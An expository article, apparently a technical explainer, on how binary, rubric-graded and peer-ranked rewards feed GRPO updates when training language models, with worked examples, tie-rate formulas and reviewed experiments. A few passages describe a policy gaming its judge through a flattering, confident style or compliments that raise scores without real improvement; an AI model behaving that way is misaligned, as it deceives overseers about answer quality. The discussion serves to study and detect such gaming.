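# Binary, graded and peer-relative rewards in training language models: what each keeps and loses about answer quality

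## How a grade becomes a training update

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on answers the model itself has written. The model answers a prompt, a grader gives the answer a number (the reward), and an optimization algorithm changes the model's parameters so that highly rewarded answers become more likely and poorly rewarded ones less likely. Developers apply it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It reached a wide public with ChatGPT, as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. There the grader is a reward model, a second network trained on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Developers have since used reinforcement learning heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result.

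A response is one complete answer that the model writes for a prompt; papers also call it a completion, rollout or trajectory. The policy is the model being trained. A group is the set of responses that the policy writes for one prompt and that the algorithm compares with one another. The grader may be a program, a reward model or a language model acting as judge. The algorithm's only information about the quality of a response is the number the grader returns, called the reward. The algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward to get the advantage, sometimes rescales it, and then raises or lowers the probability of the response in proportion to the result. Each of these steps can discard part of what the grader found.

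### Four responses, three kinds of reward

Suppose the policy writes four responses to the question "Why is July warmer than January in Europe?" Response A explains that the Earth's axis is tilted, that the tilt gives Europe steeper sunlight and longer days in July, and that the seasons are reversed in the Southern Hemisphere. Response B explains only the tilt and its effect on sunlight. Response C mentions the tilt but adds the false claim that the Earth is nearer the Sun in July. Response D makes only that false claim.

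A binary reward has two values, pass and fail. A grader that checks whether the explanation is right would give A and B a 1, and C and D a 0. In mathematics, the grader can be a program that compares the final result with a known solution. Checkable rewards like this are typically binary, as *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) notes, whereas trained reward models typically produce continuous scores.

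A graded reward has three or more ordered values, up to a continuous score. The simplest way to get one is to ask a language model for a mark from 1 to 10. A more structured way is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria against which the grader checks the response. For the question about July a rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the tilt of the Earth's axis as a cause | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
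| Explains that the tilt brings steeper sunlight and longer days | 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Avoids the claim that the Earth is nearer the Sun in July | 2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Says that the seasons are reversed in the south | 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| Gives the size of the tilt | 1 | no | no | no | no |
| **Reward** | | **0.9** | **0.8** | **0.3** | **0.0** |

The reward in the last row is a weighted sum. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it for a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ as

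$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and the verdict $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. In their experiments on medical and scientific questions a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer, and labeled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The labels carried weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively, like the "avoids" criterion in the table, so that a response earns the points by staying clear of the mistake. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave the verdicts.

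Gunjal and colleagues also tried a variant without the explicit sum, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single mark from 1 to 10, rescaled to between 0 and 1. This variant did best overall in their tests. They found fixed weights easier to interpret, but hard to tune and sometimes brittle. Pass/fail grading is a special case of the same formula, with one criterion and a weight of 1.

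Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, consider binary checklists easy to aggregate but coarse, and allow each criterion to have a graded score instead of a yes or no. Each yes/no verdict is coarser than the total, since five verdicts with the weights above can produce eleven different rewards, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. But the total doesn't show which criteria the response met. A response that names the tilt without explaining its effect scores 0.5 if it avoids the false claim and adds nothing else. A response that describes the steep light and long days but never mentions the tilt also scores 0.5.

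A peer-relative reward depends on how a response compares with other responses, for instance on its rank or on the share of comparisons that it wins. *ArenaRL* (2026) runs a tournament within the group, ranks the $N$ responses from 0 (best) to $N-1$ (worst), and sets

$$r_i = 1-\frac{\mathrm{Rank}_i}{N-1}.$$

With four responses ranked from A (best) to D (worst), the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, however much the responses differ in quality. If a response better than A replaces D, A's reward drops from 1 to 2/3 even though A is unchanged. A binary or graded reward for A would stay the same.

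These schemes differ in reward resolution, meaning how finely the reward separates responses that differ in quality. One measure is the number of reward levels, which *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) calls "reward granularity", with schemes of two to eight values between −1 and 1. Another is the number of pairs the reward puts in the right order, out of all pairs of responses that truly differ in quality. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) uses this second measure and proves that, where a pass means a perfect answer, every ordering error of a binary reward comes from a pair of imperfect answers. Responses A, B, C and D form six pairs. The binary reward separates four of them, leaving A tied with B and C tied with D, while the rubric and the ranking separate all six.

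Counting pairs doesn't measure how far apart the responses are. The rubric puts A and B 0.1 apart and B and C 0.5 apart, but the ranking makes both gaps one third. A scorer with high resolution can still be inaccurate, because it can give different scores to equally good responses. *Discretizing Reward Models* reports this fault in many popular reward models.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

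Training aims to raise the average reward. Write $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $R(x,y)$ for the reward. The direction in which to move the parameters is then the policy gradient,

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward and the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy samples. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes $y$ more likely. The reward sets how far to go in that direction. This is the core of REINFORCE, the oldest algorithm of the family.

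Applied to the rubric rewards above, the formula pushes A, B and C upward, C with its false claim included, and leaves D alone. Averaged over a great many samples this does no harm: probabilities sum to one, so the responses with the largest pushes gain at the expense of the rest. A training batch holds only a few responses per prompt, however, and the direction of any one update then depends heavily on which responses happened to turn up. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$ from every reward:

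$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The difference $A(x,y)=R(x,y)-b(x)$ is the advantage. If it is positive the update makes the response more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

It may seem odd that one can subtract a number from every reward and still climb toward the same goal. The reason, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives in a line, is that the subtracted term averages to zero. For a fixed prompt,

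$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

A baseline that does not depend on the response being graded changes the noise in the updates but not their average direction. The usual target for the baseline is the policy's expected reward on the prompt, which every algorithm has to estimate. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, stress that the stability of training depends heavily on the quality of that estimate.

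The simplest estimate is the average reward of the group. In the example it comes to 0.5 under all three schemes, which makes the advantages easy to compare:

| Response | Binary reward | Advantage | Rubric reward | Advantage | Rank reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.50 | 0.9 | +0.40 | 1.00 | +0.50 |
| B | 1 | +0.50 | 0.8 | +0.30 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| C | 0 | −0.50 | 0.3 | −0.20 | 0.33 | −0.17 |
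| D | 0 | −0.50 | 0.0 | −0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |

All three schemes push A and B up and C and D down, but by different amounts. The binary reward pushes C down as strongly as D, although C got the main cause right. The rubric pushes C down less than half as strongly as D. The ranking pushes B up about a third as strongly as A, while the rubric pushes B up three quarters as strongly as A.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

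For several years, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) was the standard algorithm for training language models on rewards. PPO gets its baseline from a value function, a separate network that learns to predict the reward still to come at each token (a word or piece of a word). This network is usually about as large as the policy, so training both together takes a lot of memory and computation. The value function is also hard to train well, because it has to be accurate at every token while the grader usually scores only the end of a response. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, replaced PPO with a new algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

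GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and computes each advantage from the group's own rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The numerator is the reward minus the group's mean, as in the table. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards spread. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with five responses to a mathematics problem, three of them correct. The mean reward is 0.6, so the correct responses get +0.4 and the wrong ones −0.6. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.49, gives about +0.82 and −1.22. For the question about July, the binary advantages become +1 and −1, and the rubric advantages become +1.09, +0.82, −0.54 and −1.36.

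The DeepSeekMath team sampled groups of 64 responses per question, Gunjal and colleagues used groups of 16, and *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used groups of 8. A smaller group's average reward is a less precise estimate of the expected reward.

The group mean includes each response's own reward, which breaks the condition that the baseline must not depend on the response. *Back to Basics* (2024) applies a stricter version to language models, the leave-one-out baseline, which averages only the rewards of the other responses. Under binary grading, the other responses in A's group average 1/3, so A's advantage becomes 2/3 instead of 1/2. Lambert shows that, before any division by the standard deviation, the advantages under the two versions always differ by the constant factor $G/(G-1)$, here 4/3. Including a response's own reward therefore changes the size of the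 step but not the comparison between responses.

GRPO updates the model's parameters using the advantage, which is the same for every token of a response. Response C has an advantage of −0.54 under the rubric, so the update makes the whole response less likely, including its correct sentence about the tilt. DeepSeekMath also explores rewards for single reasoning steps, which would let the response's two sentences receive different advantages. The algorithm multiplies the advantage by the ratio between each token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the response. If an update has already moved this ratio beyond a set margin in the desired direction, clipping removes any further push, which limits how far one batch of responses can move the policy. A separate penalty keeps the policy near a reference model, usually a copy from before the training.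 The steps are also small. DeepSeekMath used a learning rate of one millionth and made a single update per batch before sampling new responses.

### Scale, subtraction and rescaling

This process can lose information about quality at three points: the grader's scale, the subtraction of the baseline, and the division by the spread.

The grading scale determines which differences in quality are recorded before any arithmetic is done. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) models a pass/fail verdict as a hidden score that the grader compares with a cutoff. Stretching the hidden scale, so that every score moves proportionally away from the cutoff or toward it without crossing, changes no verdict. Cole constructed 14 such stretches for a judge with seven criteria on mathematics and science outputs. None were detectable from the pass/fail verdicts, but all were detectable once the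 judge had three grades. Even then, other changes remained undetectable, including any movement within a grade. No later step can restore a difference that the scale has dropped, so if A and B both receive a 1, they get the same advantage under every baseline.

Subtracting the group's average reward removes information about how good the responses are overall. If each of the four responses had scored 0.1 higher on the rubric, the advantages in the table would not change. In a uniform group, where all responses receive the same reward, every advantage is zero, whether the responses are all excellent or all useless.

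Rescaling changes the size of the differences that are left. *OmniVerifier-C1* proves that GRPO's advantages keep the order of the rewards. Because the whole group shares one divisor, the gaps between rewards also keep their proportions, but not their absolute size. With two responses, only the sign of the difference remains, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out. If the policy had written just A and B, their rubric rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 would become advantages of +1 and −1. If it had written just A and D, with rewards of 0.9 and 0, the advantages would be the same. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the division because it also gives extra weight to prompts on which the responses barely differ.

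## What a finer scale adds

A group of answers that all get the same grade takes as much work to sample and grade as any other, but the policy learns nothing from it. A finer scale can make some of these groups usable. The benefit depends on how often pass/fail grades tie.

### How often a whole group gets the same grade

Suppose that each response to a prompt passes with probability $p$, and that the policy samples $G$ responses independently. All of them pass with probability $p^G$, and all of them fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The two outcomes exclude each other, so

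$$P(\text{uniform})=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

If the policy passes a hard prompt 2% of the time, the chance that all eight responses in a group fail is $0.98^8$, or about 85%, and the chance that all eight pass is negligible. At a pass rate of 50%, each outcome has a probability of 1/256, for a total of 0.8%. At 90%, the total is about 43%, nearly all of it from groups in which every response passes.

| Pass rate $p$ | Uniform, $G=4$ | Uniform, $G=8$ | Uniform, $G=16$ | Chance that two responses tie |
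|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92% | 85% | 72% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 82% |

The last column is the expected share of pairs that tie, $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which does not depend on group size. At a pass rate of one half, hardly any groups of eight are uniform, but half of all pairs still tie.

On hard prompts, the share of uniform groups falls slowly as groups get larger. At a 2% pass rate, 27% of groups are uniform even with 64 responses each, and at a pass rate of zero every group is uniform whatever its size. The average pass rate over a whole set of prompts can also be misleading. If the policy passes half of the prompts 2% of the time and the other half 98% of the time, its average pass rate is 50%, but 85% of its groups of eight are uniform.

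With more than two reward levels, let $q_k$ be the probability that a response lands on level $k$. The same reasoning gives

$$P(\text{uniform})=\sum_{k=1}^{L} q_k^{\,G}.$$

Splitting one level into two never raises this sum, because $a^G+b^G$ is never larger than $(a+b)^G$. If a finer scale splits the failures on the prompt with the 2% pass rate, so that 58% of all responses are worthless and 40% are half right, the share of uniform groups drops from 85% to about 1.3%, and the share of tied pairs from 96% to 50%. The new level helps only to the extent that the policy's responses reach it. If 93% of the responses are worthless and only 5% are half right, 56% of the groups stay uniform.

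In the example about July, a group might have two responses like C, which names the tilt but adds the false claim, and two like D, which makes only the false claim. Pass/fail grading gives all four a score of 0, so none has an advantage. The rubric gives them 0.3, 0.3, 0 and 0, so the advantages before rescaling are +0.15 for the first two and −0.15 for the others. In a group with two responses like A and two like B, all four score 1 under pass/fail grading, but the rubric gives them advantages of +0.05 and −0.05. Partial credit therefore restores a signal on prompts that are too hard or too easy, provided the gaps in score reflect quality and not judge noise.

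### Partial credit on hard medical questions

Extremely few responses pass if only flawless ones count. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about the heart. Each question had a rubric of at least four criteria. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each criterion separately with a yes or no, and GRPO compared six responses at a time. A thousand training steps produced 6,000 judged responses, and the team applied eight reward functions to the same verdicts.

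Under the pass/fail reward, 21 of the 6,000 responses (0.35%) earned anything. Since 21 passes can fall into at most 21 groups, at least 979 of the 1,000 groups would have been uniform. Responses with 92%, 89% and 88% of the available positive points got the same zero as worthless ones. The graded rewards that the team favored gave 62.2% of the responses a reward above zero. One of them, the hybrid reward, is

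$$r=\max(0,\;15s-4.5\rho)+5\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{flawless}],$$

where $s$ is the share of the positive points that the response earns and $\rho$ the share of the negative points that it incurs. The last term adds 5 points for a response that meets every positive criterion and commits no listed fault. A response with $s=0.92$ and no faults scores 13.8 out of 20.

These figures depend as much on the position of the pass mark as on the number of levels. A binary reward that passed every response with a hybrid score above zero would also give 62.2% of all responses a positive reward. It would break many ties between responses, but it would treat a barely useful response like an excellent one. Pass/fail grading does worst when the pass mark is far from the scores of the policy's responses, and the position of the mark matters less with a graded scale.

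The evidence on whether the graded reward trains a better model is less direct, because Ahmadi and colleagues trained five policies with different rewards, none of them the pass/fail one. They tested the policies on 500 heart-related prompts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians. Training with the hybrid reward raised accuracy from 0.362 to 0.498, and a second reward, with a bonus for long rubrics, raised it to 0.502. The policy trained on the plain weighted sum of Gunjal and colleagues, which is also a graded reward, reached only 0.396, a gain that was not statistically significant. The policy trained on a single overall mark from the judge reached 0.412. A further reward, which the paper calls neural, gave all 6,000 responses a value above zero, but the policy trained on it did not differ significantly from the starting model, so avoiding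 zeros was evidently not enough to improve the model.

Ahmadi and colleagues put part of the difference down to the bonus for long rubrics, which they expect to produce larger updates on complex prompts. That explanation is hard to square with GRPO. The bonus depends only on the number of criteria, so it multiplies all six rewards in a group by the same factor $c$, and the division by the standard deviation cancels it:

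$$\frac{c\,r_i-c\,\bar r}{c\,\mathrm{std}(r)}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

The hybrid reward has no such bonus and did nearly as well. The gain may come from how the successful rewards treat faults, or from the point values of the criteria. Some of it may also come from length, since a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion. The two best policies wrote more, taking almost ten seconds per response against about six for the weighted-sum policy. The same judge model graded both the training and the test, so some of the gain could be specific to that judge.

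### Tests passed as partial credit

In programming, a grader can give partial credit without a judge's opinion by counting the tests that a program passes. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a coding agent trained this way on 1,700 tasks. For command-line tasks, the reward is the share of checks that the response satisfies. For changes to an existing code base, a response earns partial credit only if it breaks none of the tests that the old code passed. A response that satisfies all 12 checks for the requested change but breaks 1 of 100 such tests scores 0. This condition keeps a high total from hiding a serious fault, but it also brings back some ties, because every response that breaks old code scores 0 however good the rest of it is.

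Rewarding a policy for the share of tests passed seems to speed up learning more than it extends what the policy can learn. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compares this reward with a strict pass/fail reward, mainly on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The partial-credit policy was clearly ahead early in training. By the end, it was only slightly better at solving problems on the first attempt and slightly worse at solving them at least once in many attempts. The two policies learned to solve nearly the same training tasks, and in the main experiment the two sets differed by only 97 tasks.

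This pattern fits the formula for uniform groups. Early in training, passes are rare and most pass/fail groups are uniform, so partial credit provides a signal that the binary reward lacks. As the policy improves, more groups contain both passes and failures, and the advantage of the finer scale shrinks. Raising the pass rate from 2% to 10% cuts the share of eight-answer groups that are uniform from 85% to 43%.

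A finer scale should help most when the pass rate is exactly zero, because a pass/fail reward then never produces a first update. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) examines this case with generated families of programming problems, including some that the starting model never fully solved in its sampled attempts. Training began with credit for individual tests and later switched to pass/fail. Performance then rose abruptly to near mastery. The paper compares this jump to grokking, in which a model suddenly begins to generalize long after memorizing its training examples.

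It makes sense to use per-test credit first because only it can distinguish between failures while no response passes every test. Once some responses pass them all, pass/fail rewards can also differ within a group, and switching to them stops rewarding programs that pass many tests without solving the problem. For such problems, a finer scale can decide whether learning starts at all, even if it adds little at the end. The result comes from artificial problem families, each built to isolate a particular strategy. A sudden jump may be less common on ordinary programming tasks, where the model can already produce parts of many solutions.

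A denser reward can also add information that the tests don't contain. *FLARE* (2026) adds scores from a trained reward model to the final pass/fail result of coding agents working on whole repositories. With the same starting model, data and sampling budget, the policy trained with the added scores did better than the pass/fail policy on all four benchmarks. The gain does not come purely from a finer scale, because the reward model also scores how the agent worked. Comparing pass/fail with the share of tests passed better isolates the effect of a finer scale, because both rewards use the same tests and the share only reports the results in more detail.

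### Ratings in place of yes/no verdicts

Even under a rubric, yes/no verdicts on individual criteria can be too coarse. Suppose response B in the July example explains the steeper sunlight but leaves out the longer days. If the judge answers yes on that criterion, which is worth 3 of the 10 points, B's total is 0.8. If the judge instead rates the criterion 5 out of 10, the total would drop to 0.65, which would separate B from an otherwise identical response that covers both effects.

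Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, tested whether this extra detail helps. They used GRPO to train two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on the medical and scientific questions from Gunjal and colleagues, sampling eight responses per question. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B. It marked each criterion true or false in one condition and rated it from 0 to 10 in the other. In both conditions, the reward was the weighted sum of these scores.

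They measured reward resolution in two ways. The response-level tie rate is the share of pairs within a group that have exactly equal rewards, averaged over the set $\mathcal{G}$ of all groups:

$$\text{tie rate}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in \mathcal{G}}\frac{1}{\binom{m_g}{2}}\sum_{a<b}\mathbf{1}[r_{g,a}=r_{g,b}],$$

where $m_g$ is the number of responses in group $g$. The group-level uniformity rate is the share of uniform groups. A group with six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0 has 28 pairs, of which 15 tie, so its tie rate is 53.6%. It is not a uniform group, though, and adds nothing to the uniformity rate.

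Uniform groups were already rare with true/false verdicts. In the first 80 training steps, they made up between 2.6% and 8.4% of groups, depending on the policy, the judge and the subject, while 26% to 38% of pairs tied. Ratings could therefore help mainly by separating tied pairs inside groups that already had some signal. They lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniformity rate in seven.

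A separate and stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then scored the trained policies on four test sets. Each cell gives the mean score after training with true/false verdicts, followed by the mean after training with ratings:

| Policy | Judge in training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.140 / 0.139 | 0.266 / 0.255 | 0.371 / 0.400 | 0.302 / 0.333 |
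| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.158 / 0.164 | 0.280 / 0.285 | 0.383 / 0.402 | 0.334 / 0.349 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.260 / 0.252 | 0.313 / 0.315 | 0.558 / 0.555 | 0.516 / 0.505 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.261 / 0.269 | 0.321 / 0.326 | 0.557 / 0.589 | 0.522 / 0.520 |

Ratings had the higher mean in 10 of the 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, their mean was higher in seven of eight, with an average gain of 0.011. With the weaker judge, it was higher in three of eight, with an average gain of under 0.004.

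Most of these gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Only five of the 16 exceed the larger of the two standard deviations, four in favor of ratings and one in favor of true/false. Chance alone would produce ten or more wins in 16 about 23% of the time. The seven wins out of eight are stronger evidence, but each trained policy was evaluated on two of the tests, so the eight comparisons are not independent. In a further test with a 7-billion-parameter model as both policy and judge, ratings were ahead on three of four test sets. Together, these results are modest evidence for ratings, and they depend on having a capable judge.

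The finer scale also did not consistently make judges more accurate. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the combined verdicts of three stronger models. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings in all four settings, although it was the judge whose ratings led to better policies. The weaker judge was more accurate with ratings in three of four. Judges' written explanations also matched true/false verdicts better than ratings in seven of eight settings. Ratings looked more stable when a judge repeated an evaluation, but the measure favors them because a 6 after a 5 counts as 90% agreement, while a change from true to false counts as none. A reward can be useful for training if it puts more responses in roughly the right order, even if the individual verdicts are a little less accurate.

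Resolution depends on how the judge works as well as on the scale it uses. When the judge evaluated all criteria in one call instead of making one call per criterion, the possible rewards stayed the same but ties increased in seven of eight settings. In the worst case, with the weaker judge on science questions, the share of uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8%. The policy's scores on the two science tests fell from 0.558 to 0.547 and from 0.516 to 0.494.

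Another experiment in the same paper shows a similar loss of resolution with no visible harm. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true/false verdicts on medical questions without writing an explanation, the tie rate for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 34.8% to 69.4%, and the share of uniform groups rose from 6.2% to 38.8%. Test scores hardly changed, going from 0.261 to 0.262 on HealthBench and from 0.321 to 0.323 on RaR-Medicine. The tie rate measures how many comparisons the algorithm can use, but not how much the model learns from them.

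### When extra levels change almost nothing

The clearest case of a finer scale adding almost nothing comes from models that learn where to click on a screen. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*, the policy is given a screenshot and an instruction and outputs the coordinates of a point. The exact box containing the target is known, so the grader can measure the size of a miss without a judge. The two-level reward distinguishes only hits from misses. The six-level version gives −1, −0.5 or −0.1 for misses, depending on the distance, and 0.1, 0.5 or 1 for hits, with more for points near the center of the box.

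Average accuracy over three benchmarks was 65.1 with two levels, 65.2 with four, 65.2 with six and 64.8 with eight. The team chose six levels, which did best on one of the three benchmarks, but the differences are too small to justify preferring any of the four scales. The figures come from a preliminary version of the 3-billion-parameter model, and there were no repeated runs to show how much the averages vary by chance.

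A finer scale can help only a little on this test. The benchmarks count a click anywhere in the box as correct, so clicking closer to the center, which three of the six levels encourage, does not raise the score. The model had also learned most of the task from human demonstrations before reinforcement learning, which raised the final 3-billion-parameter version's average over five benchmarks only from 66.4 to 68.4. When the starting policy already hits many targets, pass/fail groups will often contain both hits and misses, so learning can start without extra credit for near misses.

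In the same project, a continuous reward did worse than the simple pass/fail reward. The continuous reward was $1-d$, where $d$ is the distance from the click to the target box divided by the largest distance possible on that screen. The team found that it gave only weak gradient signals, probably because near misses scored almost as high as hits. If the largest possible distance is 2,000 pixels, a click that misses by 20 pixels scores 0.99 and a hit scores 1, whereas the pass/fail reward gives them −1 and 1. The project's final algorithm subtracts a leave-one-out baseline and does not divide by the spread of the rewards, so a gap of 0.01 between rewards stays a gap of about 0.01 between advantages. About half of the model's misses were within a tenth of the largest distance, so they scored at least 0.9. The continuous reward had more levels than any of the other schemes, but most of its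 range separated large misses from even larger ones.

### Changes that pass/fail verdicts cannot reveal

The case for a finer scale has so far been about ties within a group, but Cole's argument is about what we can learn about a policy from its grades, even from a very large number of them.

The argument starts from the stretch of the judge's hidden scores around the pass cutoff $\tau$, which changes no verdict. Under a stretch by a factor $d>0$, a score $S$ becomes

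$$S'=\tau+d\,(S-\tau).$$

With a cutoff of 7 and $d=0.5$, hidden scores of 3, 5 and 9 become 5, 6 and 8. The two failing responses improve and the passing one gets worse, but their pass/fail grades stay the same. If the judge also has a lower cutoff at 4, separating "not met" from "partly met", the response that moved from 3 to 5 goes from "not met" to "partly met".

In general, a second cutoff reveals a stretch only if some scores cross it. The case becomes exact if the hidden scores follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The pass rate is then

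$$P(S>\tau)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu-\tau}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The pass rate determines the ratio in the brackets but not $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately. With a cutoff of 7, a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 give a pass rate of 31%, and so do a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 1. A second cutoff supplies a second ratio, and two equations are enough to find both unknowns. With the lower cutoff at 4, the share of responses above it is 84% in the first case and over 99% in the second.

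Cole proves this for several criteria at once. Each pass/fail criterion has its own stretch, which can't be detected even from how often every combination of criteria passes together. Adding pass/fail criteria to a rubric therefore makes the total finer but leaves each hidden scale undetermined. Three grades per criterion, such as 0 for not met, 0.5 for partly met and 1 for fully met, are enough to remove the stretch. More grades remove no further stretch, though they can expose some changes that three grades miss.

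The experiments support the theorem under favorable conditions. A statistical test on 1,024 outputs with three grades detected each of Cole's 14 constructed stretches, at a factor of 1.5, at least 96.5% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. The test used the exact distributions before and after the stretch, which nobody monitoring a real training run would have. The proof also requires fixed cutoffs, but on both problem sets, MATH (competition mathematics) and SciBench (university science), the estimated cutoffs drifted during training by more than sampling error would explain. If a judge becomes more lenient about partial credit, that could be mistaken for a change in the policy.

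The theory also describes how real improvement should change the grades. Cole assumes that one shared quality factor lies behind all the criteria, so a better policy moves them together. On MATH, the shared-factor prediction of changes in how often responses reached each grade had an error of 0.119, compared with 0.322 for predicting no change. On SciBench the errors were 0.076 and 0.314. On HealthBench the shared-factor prediction was worse than predicting no change, with errors of 0.142 and 0.106. Cole suggests that medical tasks are too varied for one factor, since a policy may improve on some criteria and not on others. This failure does not affect the proof about stretches, which does not assume a shared factor.

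With three grades, some changes in the hidden score still don't change the grade. If "partly met" covers hidden scores from 4 to 7, a policy can raise all its responses in that band from 4.1 to 6.9 without changing any grades. More grades narrow the bands but do not remove them.

If a policy learns a confident, flattering style that raises the judge's score on every criterion in proportion to how strongly that criterion normally responds to quality, even a continuous score cannot distinguish the change from real improvement. Cole constructed two such policies on paper for the mathematics problems. By the model's estimate, their true accuracy differed by more than 18 percentage points, but each of the 2,187 possible combinations of three grades on seven criteria was as frequent for one policy as for the other. Four searches through pools of candidate responses found no natural example that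 was completely undetectable from the grades, so it is unclear whether ordinary training would ever produce one. To detect such a change, Cole recommends evidence from outside the judge's grades, such as reference answers kept out of training or a second, independent judge.

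## When a finer scale misleads

A finer scale separates responses that a pass/fail grade would tie, whether or not they differ in quality. Suppose a judge scores two equally good explanations of the warm July at 0.81 and 0.84. Under pass/fail grading, both pass and neither has an advantage. With the finer scores, a group of just these two has advantages of −0.015 and +0.015. GRPO divides these by the spread of the scores, which turns them into −1 and +1. The update then makes one explanation less likely and the other more likely, even though they are equally good.

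Extra levels help when the true differences within a group are large compared with the judge noise. Write each score as $r=q+e$, where $q$ is the quality of the response and $e$ the judge's error. If the errors on two responses are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the better response gets the higher score with probability

$$P(\text{right order})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

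where $\delta$ is the true difference in quality. With $\sigma=0.05$, the judge orders two responses correctly 99.8% of the time if they differ by 0.2, 92% of the time if they differ by 0.1, and 66% of the time if they differ by 0.03.

The same comparison applies to a whole group. If the true qualities have a standard deviation of 0.2, quality accounts for $0.2^2/(0.2^2+0.05^2)$, or 94%, of the variance in the scores. If the responses are nearly alike, with a standard deviation of 0.02, quality accounts for only 14%. A judge can therefore be precise enough early in training, when responses vary a lot, and too noisy later, when most are good.

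Random errors favor no particular kind of response, so they largely cancel over many updates and mainly slow training. But a consistent bias pushes every update in the same direction. If the judge always gives 0.03 extra to responses that open with a compliment, the policy learns to open with compliments.

### Equally good answers, different scores

A reward model can give different scores to equally good responses, a fault that *Discretizing Reward Models* calls oversensitivity. For example, the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019" has several right answers because the tournament has singles and doubles events. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gave −18.8 to Jack Sock, a wrong answer, which is higher than Farah's score.

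The paper measures two properties separately. Let $u$ be the true quality of a response, which takes whole-number values, and let $\varepsilon$ be a tolerance below which a gap in reward counts as a tie. Discriminative ability is the chance that a better response gets a clearly higher reward,

$$D(\varepsilon)=P\big(r(a)>r(b)+\varepsilon \mid u(a)>u(b)\big),$$

and specificity is the chance that two equally good responses tie,

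$$\mathrm{Spec}(\varepsilon)=P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\varepsilon \mid u(a)=u(b)\big).$$

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. On the Wimbledon question, with a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 has a discriminative ability of 83.3% but a specificity of 25%, so its oversensitivity is 75%. Most benchmarks for reward models pair a better response with a worse one, so they measure only discriminative ability.

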